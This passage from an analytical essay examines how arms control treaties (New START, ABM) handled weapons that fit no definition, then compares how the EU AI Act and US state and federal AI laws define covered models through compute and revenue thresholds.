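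By itself, the American understanding did very little to bind Russia, because one party cannot add to the other's obligations by announcing how it reads the text. Under the general law of treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty's meaning comes from its ordinary words, read in context and in light of its purpose. A statement one side makes when ratifying becomes part of that context only if the other side accepts it. If Russia had accepted the understanding, the two countries would have had an agreed interpretation. If Russia had said nothing, the United States could have argued that Russia knew the American view when it exchanged ratification documents and let it stand. That argument is reasonable, but a signed text would be stronger.

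The negotiators could have added a signed statement about missile trains to Part Nine of the Protocol, which contains the agreed statements both countries used to settle awkward cases such as the B-1B bomber, which no longer carried nuclear weapons. They did not, so Russia's duty to count a missile train came from the definitions it had signed. The understanding put the American reading on record and made it very hard for the United States to build its own missile trains and call them exempt.

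### Counting five trains

Suppose a country builds five trains, each with six launchers, and puts one missile with four warheads on each launcher. That makes 30 launchers, 30 missiles and 120 warheads. Later the country moves all the missiles into storage. The table shows how much the trains add to each count before and after the move.

| Reading of the treaty | Trains | Toward 700 | Toward 800 | Toward 1,550 |
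|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general launcher definition applies (State Department and Senate) | Loaded | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| | Empty | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Only empty trains escape (Ford's weaker claim) | Loaded | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All trains escape (Ford's stronger claim) | Loaded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the general definition applies, unloading the trains takes the missiles and warheads out of the count, but the 30 launchers still count toward the limit of 800, which was meant to cover empty launchers.

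If only empty trains go uncounted, the difference is 30 launchers, less than 4 per cent of the limit. But the zeros in the table would stay at zero however many trains the country built. Under Ford's stronger claim, fifty loaded trains would carry 1,200 warheads and add nothing to any of the three counts.

The warhead limit would have constrained Russia more than the limit on deployed missiles and bombers. In the treaty's data exchange of September 2022, Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,549 warheads. Thirty more missiles would have fitted easily under the limit of 700, but the 120 extra warheads would have taken Russia 119 over the limit of 1,550, so it would have had to remove that many from other weapons. A country in that position could have added the trains without giving up existing weapons only if the treaty didn't count them.

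### The rules nobody wrote

Even with the counting settled, inspectors would not have known how to check a missile train. This is the missing procedure. It affected the launcher and its base much more than the missile, because the rules on serial numbers and factory notices applied to an ICBM whatever carried it. But a good many other provisions used the term "mobile launcher of ICBMs", and the committee accepted that they would not reach a railcar. They left several matters open:

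- When counting begins. A new truck launcher came under the treaty when it left the factory, and a new silo when workers had fitted and closed its door. The treaty gave no such moment for a railcar.
- Basing. Deployed launchers could be based only at ICBM bases, and paragraph 27 defines those bases only for mobile launchers and silos.
- Movement. An empty truck launcher could spend up to 30 days in transit between declared sites. The treaty had no matching rule for an empty railcar.
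- Data. Each side had to report the height, width and length of its truck launchers, and to announce any new version within five days.
- Conversion and elimination. To take a truck launcher out of the count, its owner cut the erector-launcher and its mountings off the chassis and removed the launch equipment. The Protocol did not describe what to do with a railcar.
- Inspection. At a missile base, the host had five hours to bring inspectors to a missile on a truck and twelve hours to bring them to a silo. It had no deadline for a train.

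Read literally, the treaty counted a loaded missile train as a deployed launcher and required it to be based at an ICBM base, but defined ICBM bases in a way that excluded it. Nobody seems to have taken this as a ban. Article V allowed both countries to modernise and replace their forces, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that Russia was free to deploy missile trains again. The basing rule is therefore better read as unfinished.

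Some of these gaps would have been easy to close. The commission could have set a number of hours for inspections, and New START already let each country devise its own way of eliminating a launcher and demonstrate it to the other. Basing and movement would have been harder, because a missile railcar can look much like other rolling stock, while a missile truck is large and unusual. The Russian news agency TASS reported in 2017 that the Yars, a modern Russian ICBM, weighs 50 tonnes, is 22.5 metres long and fits easily into a 24-metre railcar built for 60 tonnes. START had dealt with this problem by fixing the make-up of each train and where it parked. The commission would have had to agree on something similar or accept that American satellites might lose track of the trains.

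Clinton and Gates told the committee that the commission would work out "appropriate detailed arrangements" if the need arose. This gave the two sides a forum for discussion, but no obligation to agree and no deadline.

### Barguzin, the test that never came

In 2010 the committee thought it "highly unlikely" that Russia would build new missile trains while the treaty lasted. Russia had spent years destroying the old ones, and it needed its money for truck-mounted missiles. But Russian designers began developing a new missile train, called Barguzin, in 2012 according to Meduza, or 2013 according to TASS.

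TASS described a plan for a division of five trains, each with six launchers for Yars missiles, and each missile with four warheads. The example above uses these numbers. A source in the Russian defence industry told the agency in May 2016 that the design documents were ready and work on individual components had begun. The division was to enter service in the early 2020s, while New START was still in force.

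Barguzin never entered service. The last work on the project was a set of "pop-up" tests at Plesetsk in northern Russia, which check that a missile can be thrown clear of its launch tube. In December 2017 a defence ministry source told TASS that the project had been on hold since the autumn of 2016. Russia's armament plan for 2018 to 2027 left it out because there was not enough money for every missile programme, a reason Meduza also gave, citing the newspaper Kommersant. The defence ministry source said that Russia had given up Barguzin in favour of two other missiles, Sarmat and Rubezh, but Rubezh was soon dropped too. In 2018 The War Zone, an American defence news site, quoted a TASS source as saying that all work on Rubezh and Barguzin had stopped until the end of 2027, and that Russia would then decide whether to resume it. These accounts rest on unnamed officials, but they agree with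 each other.

The committee correctly predicted that money would be short, but not that Russia would try to build a rail-mobile system. Barguzin would have been a fairly clean test of the definitions because New START already listed its missile, the Yars, by name as the RS-24. Nobody could have disputed that the missile was covered, so any argument would have been about the railcar. In the end, Russia never had to say publicly whether it would count the railcar.

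New START expired in February 2026, almost two years before the end of Russia's pause on Barguzin. If Russia resumes the project in 2028, it will not have to count the trains under any treaty now in force.

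## See what happens to a weapon that fits no definition

New START's general definition of a launcher was broad enough to cover a missile launched from a train, but not a nuclear-armed torpedo that crosses an ocean by itself. In March 2018, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was building such a torpedo. The treaty addresses weapons like this in a single sentence, in the second paragraph of Article V.

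### New types and new kinds

Article III of the treaty lists existing models, which for Russia are five ICBMs, four submarine missiles and two bombers. A new model that met one of the existing definitions was called a "new type" and counted toward the limits automatically. Its owner had to notify the other side within five days of the first prototype reaching a declared site, and later had to exhibit the weapon so that inspectors could confirm its measurements. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), the website of the analyst Pavel Podvig, a missile within three per cent of an existing model's length and diameter was not classed as a new type.

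Under New START, a "new kind" was an offensive weapon of strategic range that met none of the treaty's definitions. If a party believed one was "emerging", Article V(2) gave it the right to "raise the question" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), includes no further steps.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says the paragraph was included "only for emphasis", since either side could already put any issue on the commission's agenda. The *Analysis* also records an understanding about disputes. If one country deployed a non-nuclear weapon of strategic range and said it was not a new kind of strategic offensive arm, and the other country disagreed, the first country had to try to resolve the matter in the commission. It did not have to delay deployment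 in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service expected the same procedure to apply to new nuclear weapons, and noted that neither side would have to agree to count a weapon just because the other asked.

Suppose one country builds the ocean-crossing torpedo and the other objects. The builder attends the meetings, explains why it thinks the treaty does not apply, and puts the torpedo into service while the talks continue. The objecting country can keep arguing or propose an amendment. It can also withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but withdrawal would also free the builder from every other limit in the treaty.

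Even if both countries had agreed that the torpedo was a strategic offensive arm, the three central limits would have had no rule for counting it. Adding a rule would have changed both sides' substantive obligations, so it would have needed a ratified amendment, not just a decision by the commission.

### Why the builder wanted a narrow clause

In 2010 the United States was the country with plans for a new kind of long-range weapon. The Pentagon was working on "conventional prompt global strike", a set of ideas for hitting distant targets very quickly without nuclear warheads. One was a glider that a rocket would accelerate to high speed.

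These plans worried Russia. Its officials argued that they might not be able to tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear, and that the United States could use such weapons to destroy important Russian targets without resorting to nuclear ones. Russia first asked for a ban on conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The United States refused, but agreed to count conventional warheads on those missiles toward the limit of 1,550. This was a small concession, since the United States expected to deploy very few of them.

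The United States wanted no limit on entirely new delivery systems. Its negotiators told Russia that future non-nuclear systems of strategic range would not be "new kinds of strategic offensive arms" unless they met one of the treaty's existing definitions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote this position into its ratification resolution and specifically protected research on weapons "capable of boosted aerodynamic flight", which meant gliders. Any limit on testing such weapons, or ban on deploying them, would be a treaty amendment and need the Senate's consent, even if the commission had agreed to it. The president also had to consult the committee's leaders at least 15 days before the commission met to consider a new kind of weapon.

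Russia's parliament responded within weeks with a ratification bill that required the commission to settle whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon "prior to the deployment" of that weapon (State Department translation, in Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution*). Sokov (2011), in *New START Ratification in Russia*, read this as a direct challenge to the Senate, aimed at American long-range conventional weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dismissed most of the Russian text as "rhetorical throat-clearing" but considered the passage on new kinds of weapons a possible exception.

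Neither parliament could change the treaty by itself, so New START entered into force with two incompatible readings of what a country had to do before deploying a new weapon. Another condition in the Russian bill, however, called for Russia itself to develop and deploy "new types and new kinds" of strategic weapons that could get past missile defences.

After 2018 the roles were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty's limits to cover Russia's new weapons, and Russian officials replied that this would take an amendment, much as the Senate had argued about American weapons eight years earlier. In both periods, the country that wanted to build new weapons preferred the narrow reading of the treaty, although the United States did not strictly contradict itself, since its earlier position concerned only non-nuclear systems.

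### Five weapons from one speech

Putin announced the weapons in a speech on 1 March 2018. David Trachtenberg (2019), a senior Pentagon official, listed five of them for the Senate: Sarmat, Avangard, Kinzhal, Burevestnik and Poseidon. Critics of New START cited the weapons as an argument against extending the treaty. *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Melamed and Rusten, 2019) compared each one with the treaty's definitions and concluded that this argument was false for two of them and misleading or irrelevant for the others.

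**Sarmat** is a very large ICBM intended to replace the Soviet-era SS-18. It met the definition of an ICBM, so the missile, its launcher and its warheads would all have counted. Vladimir Leontyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, said in November 2019 that there would be "no problems" with including it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Expresses Frustration About U.S. Stance on New START*.

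The remaining question about Sarmat was when Russia had to declare it. Russia had by then carried out three ejection tests, in which a missile is thrown out of its silo. Podvig thought Russia might have regarded the missiles in those tests as models, not prototypes, in which case it did not yet have to notify the United States. According to TASS, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told Russian television that Russia would show Sarmat to the Americans "at a certain stage". Russia flight-tested the missile from Plesetsk in April 2022, and the Pentagon said Russia had given proper notice under the treaty. A test in September 2024 appears to have destroyed the silo. In October 2025 Putin said Sarmat was not yet on duty.

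**Avangard** is a glider that a rocket carries to a great height. The glider then steers towards its target through the upper atmosphere. New START has no category for gliders. It defines a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, which a glider does not. Avangard still came under the treaty because Russia put it on the SS-19, an old ICBM that Article III lists under its Russian name, RS-18. As the missile's payload, the glider counted as one warhead.

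This result was fortunate for the United States and depended on a Russian engineering choice. If Russia had designed a new rocket that carried only gliders, it could have argued that the combination was not a ballistic missile and so not an ICBM. The Senate had preserved much the same argument for American gliders.

*Moscow Sends Warning on New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2019) reports that Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors on 24–26 November 2019. Podvig first took this as a gesture of goodwill, because the treaty counted warheads but did not otherwise regulate payloads. He then noted that Russia seemed to have declared the system a variant of the SS-19, which would have required Russia to exhibit it. Avangard went on duty that December and was still in service, in small numbers, when the treaty expired.

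It was harder to count Avangard's warheads correctly than to decide that the treaty covered it. Inspectors checked the number of warheads on a missile by looking at its front end, where the host country could cover the warheads to hide their design. The rules were written for cone-shaped warheads of a certain size. Avangard is much bigger, and Podvig pointed out that a cover large enough for it could hide more than one ordinary warhead, though probably not the six that an SS-19 could carry. Inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. START counted every SS-19 as carrying six warheads, which would have avoided the problem.

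The problem was a missing procedure, and the INF Treaty was a precedent for adding one. In 1989, after that treaty was in force, the two sides added a method for confirming that a missile carried only one warhead. Podvig thought a similar agreement was technically possible in 2019 but politically unlikely.

**Kinzhal** is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, so it is neither land-based nor submarine-launched. The treaty could have covered it only by covering the aircraft that carries it. Russia carries it on the MiG-31K, a converted fighter whose range is far below the treaty's 8,000-kilometre threshold for bombers. Carrying Kinzhal did not meet the treaty's other test, which was for aircraft with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, because Kinzhal is not a cruise missile.

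Melamed and Rusten compared the MiG-31K to American fighters that can carry nuclear bombs, which the treaty also left out. Kinzhal probably wasn't a "new kind" either, since that term applied to weapons of strategic range. It belongs with the tactical weapons that the negotiators deliberately excluded. Some speculated that Russia might also put it on the larger Tu-22M3 bomber, but even the highest estimates of that aircraft's range were about 7,000 kilometres. Russia did not have to show Kinzhal to inspectors. It has fired the missile at Ukraine, with conventional warheads, since 2022.

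**Burevestnik** is a nuclear-armed cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which could in theory give it a range of 23,000 kilometres or more. It flies on aerodynamic lift, so it is not a ballistic missile and cannot be an ICBM. New START defined cruise missiles mainly to determine which bombers to count, and Burevestnik launches from the ground. The INF Treaty covered ground-launched cruise missiles while it was in force, but Burevestnik's range exceeded the treaty's upper limit.

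**Poseidon** is a torpedo with a nuclear engine and a nuclear warhead. It is not a missile or an aircraft, so it met none of New START's definitions. Ten Poseidons would have added nothing to the treaty's three counts, while ten Sarmats with ten warheads each would have added 10 deployed missiles and bombers, 10 launchers and 100 warheads.

Burevestnik and Poseidon were therefore the real gap in the treaty's definitions, and the two weapons Article V(2) was most clearly written for. Leontyev said that neither they nor Kinzhal could come under New START without an amendment, and that Russia would then have its own list of American weapons to discuss. Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, said the new weapons were "not a subject matter of the treaty", according to TASS. Both men offered to discuss the new weapons in general talks on strategic stability. Podvig, who was sceptical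 of some of the American complaints, found the Russian legal argument convincing.

It was a good argument about the treaty's limits, but it did not remove the duty to discuss new kinds of weapons. Under Russia's own ratification bill, the commission was supposed to decide whether the treaty applied to such a weapon before anyone deployed it. Moving the subject to separate talks would have avoided that requirement.

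Russia never had to face the contradiction while the treaty was in force. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) thought Poseidon and Burevestnik were unlikely to enter service before New START expired, even if it was extended. A Burevestnik test had ended in a deadly explosion in 2019. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Putin said Russia successfully tested both weapons in late October 2025, just over three months before the treaty expired. Russia showed neither weapon to American inspectors, and no rule required it to.

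### What the commission did

The Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year, in private. Most of its published work was technical. In its first few years it agreed on procedures for inspections, on equipment to detect tampering, and on an extra measuring device for inspections at submarine bases. It also arranged for each side to share telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight), usually from one launch a year.

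It was less successful with disputes. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that US conversions of some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers were permanent. The United States insisted that its methods met the treaty's requirements. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute, even though the treaty plainly covered these weapons.

In September 2018, six months after Putin's speech about Russia's new weapons, an American official said that the United States had not yet raised them in the commission, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had done so by November 2019, the Arms Control Association reported. Neither government has published a record of the discussion, and the commission announced no decision about new kinds of weapon.

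The two sides postponed their March 2020 session because of the pandemic and met for the nineteenth and last time in October 2021. They planned another session in Cairo for late November 2022, mainly to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called it off the day before it was due to start. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, and said this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

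New START's Protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the date a party requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia refused to set a new date. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaching the treaty, which Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reports was the first such accusation. It concerned the missed meeting and the blocked inspections, not the new weapons. Russia suspended its participation three weeks later.

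The two countries did not find another place to talk. Russia rejected an American proposal for new arms control talks in early 2024. Pranay Vaddi, the senior White House official for arms control, said that as a result "we don't have a conversation to be had", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*.

### The ABM Treaty's answer to the same problem

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, handled unknown technology differently. At the time these defences consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars, but the negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job.

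Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" those three components. Article III banned deployment except at a few permitted sites. In Agreed Statement D, the two sides added that if either created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace the usual components, they would discuss specific limits in a joint commission and agree on them by amending the treaty.

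The ABM Treaty statement also required talks, but its opening words tied that duty to the general ban on deployment. A country with a working laser defence therefore could not deploy it until the other side agreed to an amendment. If the talks failed, the country had to wait, whereas under New START it could have gone ahead.

The wording still caused a serious dispute. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. If a space laser was an "ABM system", the United States could study it in a laboratory but not test it in orbit.

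In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the ABM Treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II defined ABM systems by the three components it listed in 1972, so the ban on testing applied only to those. In his reading, lasers came under Agreed Statement D, which restricted deployment but did not mention testing. He also argued that the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about future technology if the main text already covered it.

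Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this. On the traditional reading, the word "currently" showed that the three components were examples and that the definition covered anything that did the same job. Agreed Statement D still had a purpose, because it explained how the two sides could agree to permit a new system. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and the Senate's 1972 hearings and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading.

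The traditional reading was better. Sofaer's reading would have let both countries develop and test a complete space-based defence under a treaty written to prevent such defences, and it made the word "currently" almost pointless. The administration maintained that Sofaer's reading was legally correct but kept its research within the traditional limits, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond them. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

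The ABM Treaty's drafters explicitly addressed future technology and set a strict default for it, but their successors still argued for years about whether the clause covered testing. No one deployed a laser defence while the treaty was in force, but this is weak evidence that the clause prevented it, because no one had a laser defence that worked.

### What a duty to talk was worth

New START's definitions produced the best results with Russia's new weapons. Sarmat and Avangard fit those definitions, so the treaty's rules on notification and exhibition applied to them. Talks in the commission may have helped to get a clear Russian statement and an early look at Avangard. But Russia also wanted the treaty extended at the time, and Podvig thought this was why it was cooperating.

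The duty to talk under Article V(2) let the United States ask questions about Burevestnik and Poseidon, but the two governments reached no public agreement on them. Russia was still testing both weapons when the treaty expired, so the clause can't fairly be blamed for failing to stop their deployment. But if they had been ready in 2020, the clause would not have stopped Russia from deploying them. It also depended on both governments being willing to meet, and they did not meet after 2021.

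One fix is the rule that Russia's parliament wanted in 2011, which would require a country to settle the question before it deploys the weapon. The other side could then block the weapon indefinitely by refusing to agree or, as Russia did in 2022, by refusing to meet. A time limit would reduce that risk, but the treaty would then have to specify what happens when the time runs out.

A treaty can also settle particular cases in advance. Acton and Vaddi proposed that a successor to New START should list nuclear-armed, long-range glide missiles launched from the sea as a new kind of weapon that it covers. The two countries would then not need to argue about whether such a missile counts after one of them has built it. But this works only for weapons that someone has already thought of. To cover a nuclear-powered torpedo this way, New START's negotiators would have had to think of one in 2010.

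## Take apart the definitions in current AI laws

New START's limits did not cover Russia's nuclear torpedo because the treaty had no general definition of a strategic weapon. AI laws define AI broadly enough to cover almost anything people would call AI. But most of their strict duties depend on narrower definitions, based on how a developer trained a model and how much computation the training took.

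The laws also differ in whether their rules apply to a finished AI system, the model inside it, or the company that made the model. A law can cover a model for months without requiring much, because many duties begin only with an event such as the model's release.

### Five texts side by side

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The first comparable American law was *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 through *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which copies most of California's definitions. Illinois did much the same in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dates from June 2026.

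| Text | What it regulates | What brings the duties | What starts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systems | AI systems | What people use the system for | Selling the system in the EU or putting it to use |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Generality; for the heavier duties, abilities that match the most advanced models (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Release in the EU; for the heavier duties, reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it |
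| California | Developers of frontier models | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Starting to train a frontier model, releasing it, or discovering a safety incident |
| New York | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a filing before a large developer builds or runs a frontier model in the state |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a published safety framework and yearly audits from 2028 |
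| Federal draft | As in California | More than 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Much as in California |

### The broad layer

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions. According to Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, the wording closely follows a definition that governments had agreed at the OECD, and it applies however the system infers, whether by following logical rules, learning from labelled examples or learning by trial and error. The definition adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers systems whether or not they keep learning once in use.

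California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words. Engineers usually treat a model as part of a system, roughly as an engine is part of a car. Both definitions begin "an engineered or machine-based system", so they cover more than a set of trained parameters. Illinois takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and does not define "model" separately.

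The federal draft is narrower because it defines an AI model as a set of parameter values calculated "through a machine learning process on training data". That leaves out programs of hand-written rules, however capable, and might leave out future systems whose abilities do not come from learned parameters. In July 2026 the draft's sponsors introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which drops this wording and refers to the definitions in a 2020 statute instead. The House referred the bill to committee the day they introduced it. The bill grew out of the same framework as the draft, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

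The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of systems that meet its broad definition of AI and sets strict rules for others, such as screening job applicants, whatever technology the system contains. In the American texts, the broad definition is only the first of several tests. A machine built on entirely new principles could easily count as an "artificial intelligence model" in California, but its maker would have no duties under SB 53 unless the machine also met the remaining tests.

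### From model to large developer in California

A model that meets SB 53's general definition must also be a foundation model, which means meeting all three of these conditions: it was trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and is adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The generality condition depends on how the model was designed, and has no equivalent of the words "or used" in New START's definition of a launcher. A very large model trained only on protein sequences, to design new proteins, would probably not meet that condition, even if someone could use it to help make a biological weapon.

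The next test is compute. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Some researchers train models partly with integers (whole numbers) because it is cheaper. The American texts count both kinds of operation, but Article 51 of the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a developer could lower its European total by switching to integers. This would have limited effect, because the European compute figure only creates a presumption.

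California counts the operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning trains it further, often on tasks that a computer can grade. A developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages. If it uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model to predict text and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

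The duties fall on the developer. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The definition also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can fall under the law before its training passes the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering things like the model's languages and intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

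These definitions work well when one company does all the training. Suppose instead that one company trains a foundation model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the parameters, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations. The total is again 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model, but it is less clear who its frontier developer is. SB 53 requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company reached 10^26 operations on its own. On a strict reading, the model has no frontier developer, so no one has the duties that SB 53 places on frontier developers.

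A court might well reject that reading, because the threshold expressly includes the original training run and the second company did train the finished model. Illinois makes that reading easier to reject by omitting the words "the person has used". The federal draft goes further, covering any company that trained a frontier model and had enough revenue. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether doing so brings them under the law.

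### Revenue as a stand-in for size

The revenue test can exempt a young company from some duties even if it spends heavily on computing. Suppose a start-up spends $300 million on computing, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and earns $40 million in its first year. In California, New York and Illinois it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must produce the short report but not a risk framework. Under the June federal draft it is not a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million. In the EU it would face the heavier duties as soon as it offered the model there, because that classification does not depend on revenue.

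New York's original law would have treated this start-up as a large developer because it counted spending on compute. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, explain that the legislature chose spending because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue. The FRONTIER Act would bring back a spending test and combine it with a revenue test. Under that bill, a large developer must have taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.

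Another weakness in New York's amended text is that smaller developers must publish the short report, but the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing report only from large ones. A separate fine of $1,000 a day applies to anyone who runs a "large frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the law never defines "large frontier model." The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way.

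### A threshold that only creates a presumption

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, give large generative models as a typical example. The definition also mentions today's usual training method, in which a model learns from large amounts of data without human labels. The word "including" makes this method only an example, much as the word "currently" made interceptors and radars examples in the ABM Treaty.

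"Significant generality" is hard to apply without a number, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that gave one. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only transcribes speech would still fall outside, because its task is narrow. Under the guidelines, a company that builds on someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the two-company example above, the second company used about 22 per cent, so it would not become the provider.

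Providers of general-purpose models mostly have to document them and respect copyright law. The heavier duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute serves only as evidence of these capabilities. The European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

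A provider above that threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider can then try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. No presumption applies below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate a model by decision. Annex XIII lists what it should consider. The recital reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* mentions the training data, the number of business and private users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. Several of these concern what happens after training, so the Commission could designate a modest model because millions of people relied on it.

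In California, by contrast, the compute figure is part of the definition. A foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and no official can declare it one. In Europe, the same model would exceed the threshold for the presumption, and even a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could qualify if it matched the best available models.

The European test is unclear because the Act does not explain which models are the "most advanced". That could mean the best two or the best twenty. A model that matched the leaders in 2024 may also be far behind them by the end of 2026, even if it is just as capable as before. Its provider could then argue that it no longer belongs in the class, though the risk would be the same if danger depends on what a model can do and not on its rank.

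### How the EU came to regulate models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their use, on the theory that the same software might be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital. But its scope also depended partly on technology, because it defined AI as software made with techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. Lawmakers later replaced the list with more general wording from the OECD.

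OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the EU's AI Act. The draft did not suit such models well, because the developer could not know every way other companies would use its model, and a company that built the model into a recruitment tool knew little about how the developer had trained it. Lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for models, with a compute threshold to identify those that posed systemic risk. These rules were narrower and less neutral than the Act's broad definition, which the negotiations had made more neutral.

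Technological neutrality is an established principle of EU lawmaking. According to Meyers and colleagues, it can mean that the law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job, that a law should still work when technology changes, or that lawmakers should leave the choice of technology to companies and their customers. In practice, all of these meanings favour definitions based on function.

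Their example of what can go wrong is a 2002 telecommunications directive. It defined a communications *network* by its function, and that definition held up well as technology changed. But it defined a communications *service* mainly by the carrying of signals. When companies began to offer calls over the internet, the law treated those calls differently from ordinary telephone calls, which caused years of complaints about unfair competition until a new code removed the distinction. The definition of a service reflected how telephone companies worked in 2002, though both definitions had looked neutral at the time.

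Meyers and colleagues think the AI Act's compute thresholds repeat this mistake. They call them "a significant shift away from technological neutrality" and doubt that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk. The project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which the Act affects, though the paper gives only its authors' views.

The paper also sets out much of the case for thresholds. It accepts that a law may single out a technical feature that is a reasonable guide to risk, and that companies had asked for something specific they could measure. General wording can be easier for large firms to exploit and harder for small ones to apply without expensive lawyers.

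A count of operations treats different architectures alike, but not different ways of gaining the same ability. If one company needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain level and another needs only 5 × 10^24, the presumption applies only to the first. The EU gave up less neutrality than the American states did, because it kept a functional test in addition to the compute threshold. But the July 2025 guidelines move the EU closer to the American approach in practice, since a company's lawyers will check a number before they debate what "generality" means.

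### What lawmakers left out on purpose

SB 53 does not cover foundation models below its compute threshold. An earlier version covered some of them, but legislators deliberately removed them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this removal among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with an increase in the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

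The California Legislature gave a different reason in finding (k) of the law, declaring that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The two explanations are compatible, since smaller companies and their allies may have been among those objecting. But only the committee's account shows that the line also came out of a negotiation.

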